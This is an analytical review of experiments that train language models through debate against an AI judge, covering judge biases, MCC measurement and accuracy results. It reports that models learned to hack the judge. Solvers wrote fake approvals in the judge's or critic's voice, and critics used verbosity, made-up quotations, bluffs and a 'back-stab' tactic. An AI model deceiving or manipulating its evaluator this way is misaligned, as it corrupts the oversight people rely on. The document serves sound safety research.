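An earlier experiment tested the judge most directly. The researchers took speeches for wrong answers and added sentences at the beginning and end that only restated the question and gave the debater's answer. In another version, they ended the speech with a line imitating the judge's verdict format. Each change raised the error rate of the original GPT-4-Turbo by 10 percentage points, but neither had any effect on the model after it was fine-tuned on human verdicts.

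A judge biased toward confidence would reward something close to bare restatement, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning removed one such weakness. But the researchers chose both tricks themselves, and a trained debater might find others.

The researchers randomized the order in which the judge read the debaters, which kept training from exploiting position bias but didn't measure it.

Arnesen et al. report no figures for speech length. Nearly all the published speeches break off mid-sentence, both before and after DPO, which suggests a fixed length limit that debaters almost always reached. A debater therefore couldn't win by writing more than its opponent, though it could fill the space with repetition.

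The limit matters because DPO tends to lengthen answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO exploits length significantly when length is unrestricted. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, traced part of this reliance on length to the algorithm itself. Longer speeches after training would therefore not have been enough to show that the judge had a verbosity bias.

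The amount of quoting changed the most. After DPO, debaters quoted 96% more words and consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' change was barely significant. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first speeches. The debaters' increased quoting is the best evidence that they learned to inform the judge.

But debaters who quote more don't always provide more evidence. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4-Turbo saw only the quotations and tried to identify which answer they supported. It was right 59% to 72% of the time, and quotations from DPO-trained debaters were only slightly easier to classify.

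The question in one published debate was what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend. A trained debater ended both of its speeches with a long quotation in which the man kicks a broken elevator door. The quotation is genuine, so the program marked it as verified, but it is irrelevant to the question. If the judge gives weight to verified quotations regardless of their content, that is a form of authority bias that a count of quoted words can't detect. Replacing relevant quotations with irrelevant ones would have been a better test.

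In the same debate, the opponent claimed that a genuine quotation was "not present in the text", then quoted the same sentence itself. A judge that believed the accusation would have penalized the other debater for quoting accurately.

The paper doesn't measure tone either. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo look for differences between models' speeches and tested whether those differences could identify which model wrote a speech. This method could catch changes linked to confidence or authority bias. It showed that DPO had made consultants excessively formal, but not whether the formality changed any verdicts.

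The debaters' transcripts contain possible signs of the same problem. In a debate about how often two characters meet, three of the four speeches by trained debaters call the story "clear and unambiguous" and dismiss the opponent's "incomplete reading". One of these was an opening speech, written before the debater had seen its opponent's. The model before DPO also criticized speeches it hadn't seen, probably because its instructions told it to criticize the opponent, but its speeches in that debate don't contain these phrases. The researchers published debates on only two randomly chosen questions, too few to tell whether DPO taught the assertive wording.

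The researchers also had GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, judge the same models. Debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across model versions, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The lower correlation suggests that consultants had learned to please one particular judge.

The 0.98 agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo does not rule out exploitation of judge biases. Debaters improved steadily during training, so two judges could agree closely on which versions were better even if one saw much smaller differences. The two models also come from the same company and may share a bias toward confident wording or official-looking quotations. This check can detect any of the four biases if only the trained judge has it, but not if both judges do.

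### Why exploitation may have stayed small

The debaters were much weaker than the judge, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. The 8-billion-parameter debaters may lack the skill to find subtle flaws in GPT-4-Turbo's judging. The researchers used a strong judge because weaker ones had done poorly in their informal tests.

The training was also mild. The researchers trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, and they restarted from the supervised model for the second round of DPO. The penalty and the finite targets further limited how much the model could change. Arnesen et al. see signs that more training would raise accuracy, but a trick that is rare at first may become common only under stronger optimization.

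Debaters were also assigned sides, and each preference pair compared two speeches for the same answer, so the model was never rewarded for choosing a false answer that sounds plausible. Models that choose their own answers can be rewarded for this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), self-play training on math problems raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

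If both copies of a model learned the same assertive phrases, the effects may cancel out in the accuracy figures. Win rates against the model before DPO would still include any advantage from those phrases, but Arnesen et al. don't report these win rates separately for correct and wrong answers. Splitting the 82.5% win rate this way, and rewriting the winning speeches in a plainer style, would have shown much more about what the debaters learned.

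The results from consultants suggest that training against an opponent discourages some empty tactics, perhaps because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one. In later work with heavier training, Kenton and colleagues found that without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

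## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed judge (2026)

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model fairly lightly, against a judge stronger than the debaters. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in a way closer to how companies train their main models. They updated all the weights of a capable model over a long run of reinforcement learning, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In early runs, one debater learned to beat the judge by writing more. Once the researchers capped the length of its speeches, debate kept the judge reliable for much longer than training without an opponent did.

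### A solver and a critic

One model plays both the solver and the critic. The solver writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, ending in a final answer, and the critic writes a criticism of that solution. Both can reason privately before they write. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge stays the same throughout training.

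The judge votes eight times on each debate. If a share r of the votes accept the answer, the solver receives r and the critic receives 1 − r, so six accepting votes give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Nobody assigns the solver a wrong answer, and it can earn reward by being right. The critic earns more when the judge rejects the answer, so when the solution is correct, the critic can gain only by misleading the judge.

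The trained model belongs to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It starts slightly less accurate than the judge, which solves about 66% of the problems on its own, but soon overtakes it. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single solver trained on the judge's verdicts. They used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train another solver, which served as an approximate ceiling.

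After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. They say the critic may even lie, because its job is to attack the solution as strongly as it can. On this view, lying is acceptable as long as the solver ends up giving correct answers.

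### Measuring whether the judge still works

Kenton and colleagues track the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Like the macro-F1 score used by Elasky and colleagues, it prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting every answer. MCC is calculated from four counts: correct answers the judge accepts (TP), correct answers it rejects (FN), wrong answers it accepts (FP) and wrong answers it rejects (TN).

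MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table uses invented verdicts on 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| Situation | TP | FN | FP | TN | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Solver has learned to mislead the judge | 68 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 74% | 0.29 |
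| Critic has learned to mislead the judge | 20 | 50 | 2 | 28 | 48% | 0.24 |

For the first row, the formula gives (60 × 20 − 10 × 10)/√(70 × 70 × 30 × 30), or 1,100/2,100. In the second row, the judge accepts most wrong answers. Its accuracy drops by only six points, but the coefficient falls by almost half.

Kenton and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking. It could also fall without reward hacking, because the mistakes a solver still makes late in training are probably harder to spot. The solver's accuracy also affects the coefficient, but only slightly in this experiment. If the judge kept accepting the same shares of correct and wrong answers as in the first row, a rise in solver accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower the coefficient from 0.53 to 0.51.

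### The critic without word limits

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it was exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. They report in the blog post that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

The critic was almost certainly exploiting something. The solver begins with correct answers to nearly two thirds of the problems, so a critic that quickly comes to win almost every debate must be getting many correct answers rejected. The role of length is less certain. The extra words may have brought extra arguments, as in the test of longer speeches by Khan and colleagues, and the researchers give no figures for these runs. The success of word limits does not settle the matter either, because a limit leaves less room for every tactic.

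Accuracy probably collapses because the solver no longer gains by being right. If the judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong solutions earn about the same reward.

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default, unless some rule restrains the players. In their main runs, they told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to the solver's solution.

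### The solver without a critic

The solver trained alone also learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. It used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. It also began writing comments that approved its own work in the voice of the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, these impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions, and by 60%, in almost all. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

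In one published example, the solver had to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch. The boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, the secretary always types the top one, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The judge accepted the solver's answer of 128, which assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it after some of the other letters are done. In its solution, the solver wrote that the critic couldn't find any flaws and that the judge found the logic clean, though this run had no critic, and it ended with repeated assurances that the answer was right.

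An invented reviewer's approval is a fairly pure appeal to authority, but the judge might have accepted the answer without it, since the judge's own evaluation repeated the solver's false assumption. Kenton and colleagues found these habits in wrong solutions that earned high rewards. They didn't remove the comments to see whether the verdicts changed. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasive language evidently wasn't enough.

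The researchers also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The gap in performance between training problems and new ones widened a lot for the solver rewarded for correct answers, but only a little for the solver rewarded by the judge. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem.

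### Accuracy with a limited critic

The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on new problems.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues express debate's advantage as a share of the distance between the judge-only solver and the ceiling:

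(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The published intervals imply that this share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 79%. The true uncertainty is greater because the intervals treat several solutions to the same problem as independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and the ceiling comes from a single run.

The difference after the peak matters more. As training continued, accuracy declined without a critic but stayed near its peak with one. The judge's MCC also held steady for much longer with a critic. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would need a training method that doesn't lose accuracy if it runs too long.

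Slower learning may explain part of this stability. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. There is some evidence against this explanation. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training, neither role showed consistent progress after about 40% of the run, so both seem to have settled. Training an unopposed solver at the same low rate would test this explanation more directly.

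The solver in these debates did not use the fake endorsements, though it still took shortcuts. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. In some runs it was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward made it as adversarial as a critic instructed only to attack. It learned to point out steps the solver had really skipped, and to quibble over ambiguities in the problem's wording. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but seldom a majority. When it had 150 words to use, it turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues describe it using capital letters to demand that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

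Two published debates suggest why such tactics had limited effect. In one, the solver found a minimum at a value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In the other, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, and the judge checked the claim and dismissed it. Because the researchers chose which debates to publish, these examples show that the judge could check a critic's claims, but not how often it did.

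### A weakened judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer do much mathematics of its own. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs and easily swayed the judge. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. A program like the one Khan and colleagues used to check quotations would have caught some of these bluffs.

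Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weakened. The judge's MCC held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone and worst with no critic, and accuracy on new problems followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the solver trained by the weakened judge came close to the accuracy reached under the normal judge without a rebuttal. The solver's rebuttals also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read them. Rebuttals gave no advantage under the normal judge, and they had made little difference in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. They may be most useful when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluff alone.

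The researchers also told both players to mislead the weakened judge. During training, the solver soon stopped following this instruction and solved the problems properly, presumably because that was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge accepted many of them. The solver's peak accuracy was still about the same as in debates without the instruction to mislead.

### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

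In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found the same combination without instructing any model to mislead. They trained an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder questions from a public mathematics dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In the longer version of their game, the solver proposes an answer, the critic objects, the solver replies and the critic has the last word.

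The solver became more accurate on new problems. Its results fell between those of a solver trained alone on the judge's verdicts and those of one trained on correct answers. In the longer game, the judge rejected more and more correct answers after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate as a proof, in harsh, repetitive terms. It had also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then denounce it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy.

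A criticism that stays the same whether the solution is right or wrong gives no evidence of which it is, so these wins meet the definition of exploitation. They seem to reflect confidence bias, perhaps combined with the advantage of speaking last. The researchers inferred this from reading transcripts and didn't test the effects of tone and speaking order separately. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, it also rejected correct answers more often over time, though the change was slower and less extreme.

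A solver can learn from such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so correct solutions only need to receive a higher average reward than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, and the solver is right 80% of the time. The judge's accuracy is then about 28%, and its MCC is only 0.12, but training still favors correct answers because their average reward is five times as high. In the runs where Kenton and colleagues set no word limits, the critic probably removed most of even this difference in reward.

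Wells and colleagues are cautious about their results, which come from one random seed. They put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the solver trained alone, and say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. They suggest that a dishonest critic may be tolerable if developers care only about the solver's answers, but they think the judge hacking may be their most important observation.

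### Selecting among solutions and criticisms

Neither of these studies isolates how much the critic's training contributes. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) of Arcadia Alignment approached this question by selecting among samples instead of training models. For most of their results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

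From these scores they calculated what would happen if the solver kept the best of n randomly drawn solutions. If a pool holds N solutions and one of them ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of choosing it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50, the judge's favorite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The same formula with the ranking reversed describes a critic that keeps its most damaging criticism. This method scores each solution against real criticisms, whereas Khan and colleagues scored speeches against a placeholder.

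The main tests covered 28 questions, including ten programming problems. On those ten, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect and raised accuracy. On grid puzzles, the same selection method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points without a critic. Rebuttals improved results on the programs and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs.

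Selecting the most damaging criticism added almost nothing to what an ordinary critic achieved. In a follow-up analysis, extra criticisms helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged across them, which made the scores less noisy. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because they were better at finding an input on which the program fails.

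One of the examples is less reassuring than Gould and colleagues suggest. The program uses a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching diagram. In a weak criticism, the calculated average for a center point with two neighbors was 6 steps, which matched the formula, and the judge was left 59% in favor of the program. In a strong criticism, the calculated average for the same case was 4, which was presented as definitive proof that the formula was wrong, and the judge's support fell to zero. Both calculations were wrong. The correct average is 5 steps: one to the first neighbor, one back and an average of three more to reach the other.

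The strong criticism was therefore right that the formula fails, but the calculation it gave as proof was incorrect. The judge had to answer in a single word, with no room to check the calculation. If a critic made the same kind of error about a correct program, it would produce a false counterexample, and this judge might well accept that too.

### Why the results differ

Wells and colleagues blame two features of their game for the empty criticisms. The critic always gains from a rejection and gets no reward for honesty, and it speaks last. But the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues had the same incentive and, in the main experiment, also spoke last. These features therefore help explain why the critics in both studies became hostile, but not why only one study's judge resisted them.

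Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the questions Wells and colleagues used, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the earlier group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems could also encourage bluffing, because when most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to report and must get most of any further reward from false alarms.

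The judges also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could reason at length and voted eight times, and it was probably much better at mathematics than the small Llama model. The comparison with the Qwen judge suggests that a stronger judge delays the hacking but doesn't prevent it.

Speech length may matter most. The 768-token cap also applied to each speech, which allows perhaps 500 words, more than three times the longest limit Kenton and colleagues set. Their own critic dominated the game when it could write freely, so the extra length probably made a difference. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit would be a fairly inexpensive first step.

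The studies' results also differ on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with an untrained critic did no better than training the solver alone, whereas Gould and colleagues found that an untrained critic was usually enough. Selection may put less pressure on the critic than training does. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may favor "universal judge-hacking", meaning tricks that work on every question. A solver trained for long enough could also learn what a fixed critic tends to miss, while a critic trained alongside it could adapt.

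### What word limits may cost

Runs that limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words reached similar peak accuracy. But short limits suit competition mathematics, where a critic can often identify a decisive error in a sentence or two. Kenton and colleagues worry that a limited critic won't have room to explain subtler errors, so the judge may accept flawed solutions that a longer criticism would have exposed. This would probably be a bigger problem for a long research report, where the critic may have to explain several connected passages.

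Even in mathematics, pointing out one bad step doesn't always settle the verdict, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. The judge may then need to solve the problem again. The researchers note that this removes some of the advantage of checking only one disputed step.

Other rules might restrain the critic with less loss. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such fixes would last or whether the critic would learn subtler tricks. Kenton and colleagues hope that different protocols or better instructions for the judge might help.

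Giving the critic more room would help only if the judge responded to how the critic used it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that its verdict was too hard to change.
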